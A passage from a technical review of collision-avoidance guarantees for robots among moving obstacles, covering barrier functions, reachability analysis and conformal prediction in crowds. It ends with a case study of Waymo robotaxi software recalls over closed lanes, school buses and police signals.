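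The conflict remains even when the conditions are merged into one. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) combines hundreds of barrier functions into a single smooth function that is non-negative only if all of them are, which keeps the computation small. But when the robot is exactly midway between two equal obstacles, their influences cancel, and no command has any immediate effect on the combined function.

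Haraldsen and colleagues state that their vehicle is safe among several obstacles if the individual manoeuvres are compatible, but they do not prove when this is the case. Wu (2011) explains in *Guaranteed Avoidance of Unpredictable, Dynamically Constrained Obstacles using Velocity Obstacle Sets* that a robot can become surrounded long before any single collision is imminent. The filter may therefore react too late for the robot to escape.

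Wu's planner looks infinitely far ahead. It assumes that each obstacle moves forward at a fixed speed and can turn in any way up to a maximum rate. For each obstacle, the planner combines the velocity obstacles of every path the obstacle could take into one set of velocities that might lead to a collision at some time. This set stays bounded even over an infinite future, unlike the region the obstacle could reach.

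A robot that starts in a suitable position and chooses a velocity outside all these sets can hold that velocity forever without being hit. In Wu's simulations, a shorter look-ahead generally produced more direct routes but removed the guarantee. The assumption of fixed speed and limited turning suits aircraft better than pedestrians, who can stop and turn on the spot.

### When the filter has to estimate the obstacle's speed

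A filter that always assumes the top speed V makes the robot retreat even from people who are only passing by. Many designers therefore replace V with an estimate based on the obstacle's past positions, but this estimate can be wrong.

If a tracker estimates an obstacle's speed from two positions measured 0.1 s apart, each with an error of up to 2 cm, the estimate can be off by 0.4 m/s. Averaging over one second reduces this error to 0.04 m/s but makes the estimate lag. Half a second after a stationary obstacle starts moving at 1.5 m/s, its estimated speed is only 0.75 m/s. The problem is worse for filters that also use the obstacle's acceleration, such as the one by Haraldsen and colleagues. Three positions with the same errors and spacing can give an acceleration that is off by 8 m/s².

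If the filter underestimates the approach speed by e, it guarantees only that dh/dt ≥ −a·h − e. The barrier function can then fall below zero, but not below −e/a if it starts above that value. With e = 0.75 m/s and a = 1 per second, the obstacle could come up to 0.75 m closer than the filter is supposed to allow. The designer can add that distance to the margin, or have the filter add e to the required speed at every step, which makes the condition robust to any error up to e. In both cases the designer has to know the largest possible error, and the robot has to be fast enough to compensate for it.

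Sawarkar, Sangeerth and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding Mode Control for Safe Trajectory Tracking with Moving Obstacles Avoidance*, use a robust term for disturbances to the robot itself, such as wheel slip. Their filter calculates the worst effect that a disturbance of known maximum size can have on h and adds a safety margin of that size. They assume the obstacle's movement is known, so the margin does not protect the robot from a wrong estimate of that movement.

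### Obstacles that grow

The forbidden region around an obstacle can also change size, for example when a crane extends its load and needs a wider exclusion zone. If the zone's radius grows at g metres per second, the gap shrinks at that rate even when nothing moves, and the condition becomes u ≥ V + g − a·h. A zone that grows in one jump presents the same problem as the slamming door.

For more complicated robots, finding a valid barrier function can take a lot of computation, and even a small change in the expected movement may mean computing it again. Wiltz and Dimarogonas avoid this by writing the function as b(x) + λ(t). The term b(x) describes what the robot can do and stays fixed, while the designer can later choose λ(t), which describes how the constraint grows or shrinks.

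This requires a b that remains valid somewhat outside its safe set, where b lies between −Λ and 0 for some positive Λ. In that zone the condition requires b to rise, so the robot must be able to return to the safe set at some minimum rate. The designer then allows the robot into part of this zone and uses its ability to return to compensate for the movement of the constraint. The speed at which the constraint may change therefore depends on how fast the robot can return.

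Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances*, extend the method to constraints that change position, for robots that behave the same way wherever they are. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on how fast the constraint changes, not the path it will follow. For example, if a drone that chooses its velocity directly has to stay above a circular landing pad on a moving ship, the paper's limit allows the pad to move no faster than the drone's top speed. The speed ratio therefore applies to staying inside a moving region as well as outside one.

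### Recovering from a violation

The conditions so far assume that the robot starts inside the safe set. If an obstacle appears suddenly, h may already be negative when the filter first detects it. The same problem arises in the roundabout control studied in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026), where an automated vehicle entering a new section often fails to meet the condition for merging safely at the next junction.

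Chen and colleagues replace the target h ≥ 0 with a curve that starts at the current negative value and rises to zero at a chosen time. The filter keeps h on this curve. Suppose a drone is 0.5 m inside its margin and the obstacle keeps approaching at 1.5 m/s. If the curve is a straight line, the drone has to retreat at 1.75 m/s to recover in 2 s, or at 2.5 m/s to recover in 0.5 s. If the drone cannot fly that fast, the curve is infeasible and the designer must choose a later time.

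Chen and colleagues report that the method improved feasibility and performance over a standard recovery method in simulations of the roundabout. It can help only if a negative h means that the robot has lost its margin but has not yet collided. The robot has no guarantee until the chosen time.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

All these barrier functions only approximate the safe set. They may exclude states from which the robot could still escape, or require a speed it can't reach. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the set exactly by treating the encounter as a pursuit game, in which the robot maximizes the smallest future gap and the obstacle minimizes it. The value W(x, t) is the smallest gap from time t to the end of the game when both play optimally. If W is negative, the obstacle can force a collision.

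The calculation starts at the end of the game, where W equals the gap h, and works backwards using the equation

min{h − W, ∂W/∂t + max over u, min over d of (∂W/∂x)·f(x, u, d)} = 0

where d is the obstacle's move. There are two cases. If the gap will never be smaller than it is now, W equals h. Otherwise the smallest gap lies in the future, and W stays constant along the path that results from the best moves of both sides.

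If the robot that chooses its velocity is slower than the obstacle, the solution is W = h − (V − U)·s, where s is the time left in the game. In the example, W = 2 − 0.5s, which reaches zero at s = 4 seconds. If the robot is at least as fast as the obstacle, W = h for a game of any length. The speed-ratio result is therefore exact on open ground, and no other filter could do better.

The same equation covers limited acceleration, limited steering and several obstacles at once, but a computer usually has to solve it on a grid of states. With 100 grid values for each state variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion, which take up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. A common drone model has 13 variables for position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so it would need 10^26 points. Each additional obstacle adds more variables.

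*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* replaces the calculation made during the drive with neural networks trained beforehand on solved games. W can never exceed the current gap, so the robot measures the gap directly and the network predicts only how much to subtract for the robot's dynamics. This amount can't be negative, so even a badly trained network never marks the inside of a detected obstacle as safe.

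The network can still mark an inevitable collision state as safe. For example, the robot rolling at 1 m/s towards a closed door needs 0.5 m to brake. At a distance of 0.3 m, the correct value is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 m. If the network subtracts only 0.25 m, the result is +0.05 m, and the filter lets the robot continue. For this reason, the dissertation calls its learned functions barrier candidates.

For moving obstacles, the dissertation trains a network on games between the robot and one obstacle, then combines the results for all the obstacles present. This avoids the extra variables, but a robot that could escape each obstacle separately may be unable to escape all of them at once. In simulations and in experiments with ground and flying robots, the learned functions prevented collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives, especially when obstacles moved. Another method generates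 training data without a grid and handles systems with up to 13 state variables. These results suggest that the networks are useful in the situations tested, but they do not restore the exact guarantee.

### Tests on real robots

Sawarkar and colleagues tested their filter on two small robots in a laboratory. One, a wheeled TurtleBot3 limited to 0.2 m/s, had to follow a looping path while an obstacle drove at 0.16 m/s around a circle with a radius of 0.8 m. The other was an F1Tenth, a model racing car with a speed range of 0.25 to 3 m/s. They do not give the obstacle's speed for the F1Tenth test. They also simulated a drone.

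They report accurate tracking and no safety violations, but not how many runs they made. The published formula for the TurtleBot3's path implies speeds of up to about 1.4 m/s, almost seven times the robot's stated limit, so either the formula or the limit is probably misprinted.

The conditions were also favourable. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the obstacle, and the filter assumed that the obstacle either moved in a straight line at constant speed or followed a known circle. The TurtleBot3 was slightly faster than its obstacle. The experiments therefore show that the filter works on a real robot, but not that it works when the obstacle's speed has to be estimated. In the UR10e study by Parma and colleagues, the barrier function became negative when a person approached faster than predicted.

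Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their filter under harder conditions, on a Spot four-legged robot that inspected underground corridors using only onboard sensors. The filter treated every lidar point within 3.5 m of the robot as an obstacle with its own barrier function. It handled 800 to 1,300 of these points at once and solved the optimisation in less than 12 microseconds on average.

During one test, somebody moved a chair towards the robot, and later a door opened into its path. The robot moved away both times and then continued its inspection. The paper does not give the speed of the chair or the door. Its derivation assumes stationary obstacles, so ∂h/∂t includes only the effect of the robot's own turning. By the earlier calculation, a filter with a = 2 that does not account for an approach at 0.5 m/s can lose 0.25 m of its margin. A large margin can absorb that, but a person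 running towards the robot at 3 m/s would use up 1.5 m.

In another test, the robot's estimate of its own position jumped by more than 100 m because one stretch of corridor looked like another. The controller then steered it towards a wall at full speed. The barrier function briefly became negative, meaning that something had entered the safety zone around the robot, but the filter turned the robot away before it hit the wall. This worked because the filter uses the positions of lidar points relative to the robot, not the robot's position on the map. The robot then walked safely through a doorway towards a goal that was in the wrong place.

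The clearest failure came from an overly cautious filter. It enforced a circular safety distance of 0.8 m around every lidar point, so the forbidden regions closed a gap between a door and a misplaced object, even though the robot could fit through. The robot got stuck because the controller kept driving it forward while the filter kept pushing it back. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the circle with an ellipse that extends 0.9 m to the front and back but only 0.45 m to each side, and the robot then walked through the gap.

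## Robots in crowds that rely on learned predictions

In a crowd, obstacles usually approach a robot from several sides. Suppose 20 people stand in a hall 12 m square, and each may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s. After one second, each person could be anywhere in a disc of 7.1 m². The 20 discs total 141 m², almost the area of the hall, although some overlap and leave gaps. After two seconds they total nearly four times the hall's area, and a planner that treats them all as forbidden is unlikely to find a route.

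*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) argues that a robot can avoid this problem by anticipating that people will make room for it, as pedestrians do for each other. The robot then needs to predict what people will do and estimate how reliable that prediction is.

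### Turning past errors into a radius

A neural network trained on recorded walks can predict where each person is likely to go. The prediction leaves far more free space than a disc that covers every possibility, but it may be wrong, and the network does not indicate by how much. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, therefore measure the network's errors on walks that it did not see in training. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, converts these errors into a margin:

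1. Take n recorded walks that played no part in the training.
2. Let the network predict a position in each walk, and measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the n errors by size and pick the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest, where δ is the accepted risk and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. During operation, draw a circle with this radius around the network's next prediction.

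With 19 recorded errors and an accepted risk of 10%, step 3 picks the 18th smallest. If the next walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among all 20 errors. It lies within the circle if its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any network and any pattern of errors, though a poor network gets a larger circle.

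The 90% is an average over everyone the robot might meet. If nine visitors in ten walk and one runs, a circle that contains every walker and no runner satisfies it. The 90% is also an average over all the recordings the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a circle that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, guard against this by choosing a higher rank. With 1,000 recordings, their formula picks the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, so the designer can be 95% confident that the circle covers at least 90% of future cases.

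### Why long plans need many recordings

The robot can come too close to somebody at any step of its plan, so Lindemann and colleagues split the accepted risk evenly among the steps. The chance that at least one circle fails is at most the sum of each circle's chance of failing, so a total risk of 5% over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step.

The rank in step 3 must not exceed the number of recordings, or the radius is infinite. This requires

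(n + 1) × 0.0025 ≥ 1

so the designer needs at least 399 recorded trajectories. With exactly 399, the rule picks the largest error of all, and one person who behaved oddly determines the radius. A single step with a 5% risk would need only 19 recordings.

In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) avoid splitting the risk by giving each recorded trajectory a single score. A 20-step mission has 210 pairs of a time when the network predicts and a later time it predicts for. For each pair, they divide the prediction error by the largest error for that pair in the training data, so that long-range predictions do not dominate. The trajectory's score is the largest of the 210 ratios. They rank the scores as in step 3, then multiply the chosen score by each pair's largest training error to get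 that pair's radius. All 210 circles then hold simultaneously with the stated probability, and a 5% risk again requires only 19 recordings.

### Planning around the circles

The planner keeps each planned position at least the safety distance plus the radius away from the predicted position. With a safety distance of 0.5 m and a radius of 0.4 m, the robot plans to stay at least 0.9 m from the network's predicted position for the person. If the prediction is off by no more than 0.4 m, the person is at least 0.5 m away.

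Lindemann and colleagues use model predictive control and prove that the robot keeps its safety distance throughout the mission with the chosen probability, provided the planner finds a solution at every step. They assume that it will, but do not prove it. The earlier proof of recursive feasibility required that new information never rule out more space, and a network can easily break that condition when it changes its prediction.

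Suppose a robot and a person share a corridor, and the robot plans to finish at the 7 m mark. The network first predicts that the person will be at 5 m by then, with a radius of 1.5 m, so the planner forbids 3.5 to 6.5 m. Two steps later, the network predicts 7 m with a radius of 1 m. The planner now forbids 6 to 8 m, including the robot's destination, and has no solution.

Stamouli and colleagues solve this by keeping the old circle as well. If both circles are right, the person must end up where they overlap, between 6 and 6.5 m, so the planner needs to forbid only that stretch. In general, it permits any position outside at least one of the circles issued so far for that moment. A new circle can therefore shrink the forbidden region but never enlarge it, so the rest of the old plan remains valid. The planner always plans to the end of the mission, over a horizon that shrinks with every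 step, so it never has to extend the old plan, and if the first planning problem has a solution, all the later ones do too.

The drawback is that the robot may head for a place where the latest prediction puts the person, because an older prediction ruled out the person being there. The guarantee allows this, since it covers all the circles together. But it holds only on average over all missions, and the chance that a circle is wrong may be much higher in missions where successive predictions disagree.

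### Tests with simulated pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues first tested their method in a simulation with three pedestrians. They calibrated the radii on 2,000 trajectories for a total risk of 5% over 20 steps. In 498 of 500 new trajectories (99.6%), the pedestrians stayed within all the circles predicted at the start. Splitting the risk across the steps is cautious because an error at one step often continues into the next, and adding up the risks for each step counts it each time.

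Lindemann and colleagues then simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. In 100 runs, the car broke its safety distance once. This is a good result, but the theorem does not strictly cover it. The runs lasted 60 steps, but they split the 5% risk over only 30 because they had too few recordings, so the same reasoning allows a 10% risk for a full run. They also used the smallest of the radii calculated for different times, and let the planner relax the distance constraint, with a penalty, when it could not be met. They do not state whether the one violation was a collision.

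Stamouli and colleagues calibrated their method on 610 trajectories for a risk of 10%. Their circles contained 973 of 1,000 new trajectories, compared with 984 for the method of Lindemann and colleagues. Both exceed the required 900, and Stamouli's circles contained fewer because they were smaller, which leaves the robot more room. In the one run they compared in detail, Lindemann's method could not find a solution at the second step, as in the corridor example, while Stamouli's continued to find one. Stamouli and colleagues do not report a collision rate.

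In all these tests, the new pedestrians came from the same simulator as the recorded ones, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show what happens when people behave differently.

### Pedestrians who react to the robot

The robot's movements can change how people walk. Suppose a designer records pedestrians while the robot drives cautiously and far away from them. They walk straight on, so the prediction errors and the resulting radius are small. When the robot then drives closer, people dodge it, and the predictions that produced the small radius no longer match how they walk. Both Lindemann and colleagues and Stamouli and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not affect how people walk.

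Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, deliberately using a predictor that does not account for this reaction. They wanted the pedestrian to stay within the predicted circles in 90% of runs. The share fell to near zero when they calibrated only once, on pedestrians who did not react. It also fell to near zero when they recalibrated after each change of plan, and did not recover until the plan had settled. Leaving the circles is not necessarily dangerous here, because the pedestrian moves away from the car, but the 90% figure no longer described how often the pedestrian stayed inside them.

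Their remedy is to enlarge the radius before the robot changes its behaviour. Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the latest recordings call for, and k a limit on how far people's positions can shift per metre of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the next radius s has to satisfy

s = q + k(r − s), which gives s = (q + kr)/(1 + k)

In a second simulation, with a drone among five others, r = 8 m, q = 1.31 m and k = 0.6 gave a next radius of 3.82 m. The radius shrank gradually, with new recordings at each stage, and was about 1 m after five updates. In the pedestrian simulation, the same approach kept coverage at its target while the radius settled at about 0.78 m.

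The safety proof requires an initial radius already known to be safe and a known limit on how strongly people react. Engineers can estimate this limit from data, but the estimate can be too low. The proof that the radius settles also requires k below one third, so it does not cover the drone test, where the radius settled anyway. The drone test is weak evidence of safety because none of the four methods compared caused a collision.

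*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) also deals with this circularity by alternating between planning the robot's path and recalibrating the predictions for that path. It reports a good balance between efficiency and reliable uncertainty estimates in simulated crowds. It leaves for future work the case where the planner finds no solution.

### Circles that adapt during operation

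Recalibrating between missions does not help a robot that arrives at a new site, where people may walk faster or in different patterns. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin after every prediction. In a simple version, the robot adds g(1 − α) directly to the radius after a miss and subtracts gα after a hit, where α is the target miss rate and g is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.1 m, the radius grows by 9 cm after each miss and shrinks by 1 cm after each hit.

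After T predictions with M misses, the radius has changed by g(M − αT) in total. Rearranging this gives

M/T = α + (change in radius)/(gT)

Prediction errors have an upper limit, and no misses occur while the radius exceeds it. The change in radius therefore stays bounded, and the miss rate approaches α over a long run, even if the crowd's behaviour changes and future errors do not resemble past ones.

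But the guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. A robot could meet a 10% target by treating the whole hall as forbidden in nine of every ten steps and ignoring everyone in the tenth. If the radius in the example has grown by 1 m, the miss rate is 11% after 1,000 predictions but 30% after 50. Misses also tend to cluster just after the crowd changes. If people suddenly become less predictable and the radius is 0.5 m too small, correcting it takes six misses, or 1.5 s at four predictions per second.

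Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured how well adaptive regions work when the crowd changes. They replaced the circles with ellipses, because a network's errors are often larger in one direction than in others. They then trained a robot by trial and error, penalizing it for entering these regions or coming too close to people. The table shows the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision, with 1,250 runs for each figure. CrowdNav++, an earlier method, uses predictions without measuring their uncertainty, and GenSafeNav uses adaptive circles.

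| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | GenSafeNav | Adaptive ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 12.40% | 2.72% | 2.24% |
| Streams merging | 35.12% | 19.92% | 13.28% |
| Streams crossing | 39.44% | 26.80% | 21.36% |
| Most people speed up | 45.84% | 30.08% | 24.32% |

Adaptive regions help, but even with ellipses the robot collided 6 to 11 times as often in unfamiliar crowds. Part of the increase may have been unavoidable, because the crossing pedestrians walked at about 1.8 m/s and the robot's top speed was about 1 m/s.

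The regions also fell short of their target, which was to contain the person's actual position 90% of the time. In the crossing streams, the circles for the next step contained it 77% of the time on average, and only 52% at one of the moments that Li and colleagues report. The ellipses covered far less area, yet they reached 81% on average and 74% at that moment. Li and colleagues explain that they cap the size of the regions to keep the robot from freezing, which removes the long-run guarantee. The cap takes effect when the predictions are at their worst.

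### What to do when no path is free

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard adaptive rule without a cap in simulations with eight pedestrians. The rule repeatedly produced infinitely large regions, and a planner that treated them as forbidden reached its goal in only 20% of runs. With the paper's own rule, which prevents infinitely large regions, the robot always reached its goal.

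Their planner also penalises plans that enter the regions rather than forbidding them, so it always produces a candidate plan. A separate check then tests whether the plan stays clear of every region. If it does not, the robot tries a small set of manoeuvres, such as holding still or braking while turning. If none of them passes the check, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified option.

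Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of steps at which the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of the target miss rate, the share of steps with an undetected pedestrian or no certified option, and a term that shrinks over time. Counting steps with no certified option is more realistic than assuming that a safe one always exists, but the guarantee becomes weak in dense crowds, where certified options are rare. They do not report how often the robot had none. The last term shrinks very slowly. Its size depends on a tuning constant, and if that constant is 1, the term is still about 21 percentage points after 2,000 steps and 11 after a million.

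In the main comparison, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10% for each of nine combinations of crowd pattern and density. Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials per combination, so even a combination with no collisions could have a true collision rate of up to about 26%. In the test of the adaptive rules, the planner that kept stalling collided in 10% of runs and the new method in 20%, a difference too small to show which planner is safer. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but report no collision figures for it.

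### Statistical or worst-case margins

Worst-case margins do not depend on who is in the crowd or how people react to the robot, which is the best argument for using them. Pedestrians who dodge, hesitate or come from another city still stay within the assumed maximum walking speed unless they run. The guarantee holds at every moment for everyone who stays within that speed, whereas a statistical guarantee can fail every time for the same kind of person.

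Statistical margins also need a lot of data to certify very small risks. Certifying a risk of one in a million per trip would require 999,999 recorded trajectories, and more if the risk were split over several steps. Even a 5% risk per trip amounts to an average of one failure a day for a robot that makes 20 trips daily.

The strongest case for statistical margins is that a robot has to move to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider it overly conservative to enforce safety against every permissible movement. People rarely turn round and walk straight at a robot, and a planner that always guards against this gives up nearly all the free space, as with the discs in the hall. The operator can also check the statistical claim by counting how often people leave their circles, and can slow the robot down when the rate rises.

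However, the freezing problem mainly affects planners that require a collision-free path far into the future. Passive safety does not require one. At 0.3 m/s, the ground robot from the computer-checked proof needs 0.53 m of clear space before it may accelerate, compared with 1.38 m at 1 m/s. In a crowd it would often have to creep, but it would not have to stand still until everyone had left.

A designer can therefore use learned predictions to choose the route and a worst-case braking check to limit the speed, as automated cars combine an ordinary planner with a fail-safe trajectory. A wrong prediction then delays the robot rather than endangering people, as long as nobody moves faster than the check assumes. The safety case has to depend on statistical margins alone only if the robot must move through the crowd faster than the braking check allows. That risk is easier to accept for a light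 robot at walking pace than for a car.

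## Robotaxis that met closed lanes, school buses and police signals

A braking check keeps a car from hitting people who move no faster than the check assumes, but it doesn't keep the car out of a lane that road workers closed an hour earlier if the software still treats that lane as open. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this kind of trouble repeatedly between September 2025 and November 2026. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, passed stopped school buses and, in one case, moved off after a police officer had signalled the car to stop. These forbidden regions take effect abruptly, while a pedestrian approaches at a limited speed.

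Much of the evidence comes from the recall reports that Waymo has to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so a recall usually means updating their software while they stay in service. The reports are Waymo's own account, but they are fairly specific about causes. In some cases the software failed to recognise a closure. In others it ranked another concern above the rule, or stopped applying a rule once something hid the signal.

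### Closures that the software did not recognise

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 April 2026, one drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs.

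These closures were scheduled in advance. A planning agent that has the schedule can treat each closure as a constraint that starts and ends at known times, and check its route before setting off. Without the schedule, the car has to recognise a sign at the ramp.

Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, said that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance and that the car sped up (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

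Twelve of these thirteen incidents happened on two days. If fifty cars met a closure on 18 May, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing it, the chance of seven misses would be about one in ten trillion. The misses were almost certainly connected, which is unsurprising because the cars run the same software. Thousands of successful trips past ordinary closures are therefore weak evidence that the cars can handle an unusual layout of cones, since every car that meets it may fail.

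### When another concern outranks the rule

Failed recognition may not explain all the Bay Area incidents, because Waymo also reports that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. An earlier recall over school buses shows more clearly how a car can break a rule its software has recognised.

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The software is also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on.

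These features caused no such problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. During some encounters with school buses, the new predictions led the software to conclude that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the predictions could easily have missed their effect on a rule elsewhere in the system.

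A car whose planner adds up penalties can stop correctly for a school bus and still leave too soon. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for passing the bus and 2 points for each second that the car blocks a priority vehicle. If the planner expects to block the vehicle for more than five seconds, passing the bus has the lower penalty. Raising the penalty for passing to 100 points only moves the threshold to 50 seconds. A strict ranking has no such threshold, because the planner considers the less important rule only when choosing among actions that satisfy the more important one. Waymo's fix reversed the priority in this case, so that staying stopped for the bus comes before clearing the way for the priority vehicle.

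Freeway closures are harder to rank against other hazards. If a lorry swerves into the car's lane, driving between the cones may be the only way to avoid a crash, so the closure cannot always come first. But workers may be standing behind the cones, and a slow or untidy merge does not justify driving towards them. The software has to estimate how serious the other hazard is, and if it overestimates, it may enter a closure it has correctly recognised.

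Waymo's June remedy changed this ranking and improved recognition. It also makes the car slow down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. This is sensible because the car can slow down before the software is certain that it is in one. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 134 m to stop from 29 m/s (65 mph), but only 41 m from half that speed.

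### School bus violations after the fix

The first known incident that Waymo attributes to the fault took place on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks later, on 17 November. By then its cars had passed many school buses in Austin, Texas. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes a letter in which the city's school district documented 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

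The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses pick up and drop off students. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The district says Waymo refused, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo*.

Waymo could have used the pause to test whether the fix worked. A car cannot know in advance when a particular bus will extend its stop arm, but the hours when buses run are public. Staying off the road during those hours would have replaced many unannounced changes with a timetable, though Waymo would have lost several hours of service each school day.

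On 1 December, after Waymo had completed the fix, one of its cars passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* that the Austin count had reached 20 violations by 5 December, when Atlanta's school district knew of six. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the Austin count was 24 by mid-January, with the latest violation on 12 January.

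The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the ranking fault, fewer than half of the 26 cases the two districts had counted by 5 December. The two figures may not be fully comparable, but the gap and the later violations suggest that the ranking fault was not the only cause, or that the fix did not fully remove it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a violation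 leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The National Transportation Safety Board is separately investigating a school bus incident from January.

### A police officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the company's account. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the intersection appeared clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* probably describes the same crash, which it places in Austin. It gives a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries.

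Robots in earlier examples dealt with hidden people by assuming that somebody might be there. With a hidden officer, the car has to remember a signal it has already seen. An order to stop remains in force until the officer, or somebody with the same authority, lifts it, and losing sight of the officer is not evidence that this has happened. Software that works out the rules afresh from each camera image can lose the order when a passing lorry blocks the view. It has to store the order and delete it only when there is evidence that the order has been lifted.

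The area that a hidden pedestrian could have reached grows every second, but a hidden officer's order stays the same, and the car can comply by waiting. It is harder to decide when to stop waiting, because the officer may have left without giving another signal. A car that waits indefinitely can block the intersection for everyone else, including emergency vehicles, but driving on after a fixed time limit would only delay the original fault. The car could instead ask a remote operator for help when the time limit is reached.

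Dropping the officer's order can also weaken the car's other protections. The verifier that Pek and Althoff tested predicts only legal behaviour unless somebody has already broken a rule. If the car's software no longer accounts for the officer, it may predict that cross traffic will stop at a red light when the officer has just waved that traffic through. The verifier could then approve a plan that leads into another car's path.

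Waymo began installing an update for police signals in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, about six months after the crash. It filed the corresponding recall, 26E087, on 19 November, the same day it filed a new recall for freeway closures.

### Why a speed bound does not cover these faults

The planner adds its safety margin to G(t), the region the software treats as forbidden, which may differ from the actual forbidden region F(t). If G(t) is missing 500 m of closed lane, no reasonable margin around the remaining obstacles will keep the car out of that lane. The proofs for moving obstacles are still mathematically valid, but their assumption that G(t) contains F(t) was false here.

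A minimum notice period would not have been enough either. A car that needs 134 m to stop and can see the cones from 200 m away has more than two seconds to spare, and the bus in Austin had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. A car with faster sensors or stronger brakes would have made the same mistake with the same software.

Another incident involved a forbidden region that moved slowly and in plain view. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, California Highway Patrol cars were carrying out a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the vehicles behind it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The Waymo had to stay out of the free space beside and ahead of the police cars, as well as avoid hitting them. A planner can use a bound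 on the police cars' speed to work out where they could go, but it cannot infer from that bound that overtaking them is forbidden.

A guarantee for such rules has to set a statistical limit on how often the software fails to detect a rule, gives it the wrong priority or fails to retain it. A large fleet tests that limit quickly. If software correctly handled 99.9% of closures and the fleet met 1,000 of them a week, an average of one car a week would enter a closure.

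### Withdrawing from the freeway

Waymo restricted its freeway service several times in 2026. The dates below come from the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, the amended version it received on 2 July, and reports by CBS News and Rivers, Wilkins (2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*) and Hogan (*Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
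| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving after the Bay Area incidents |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
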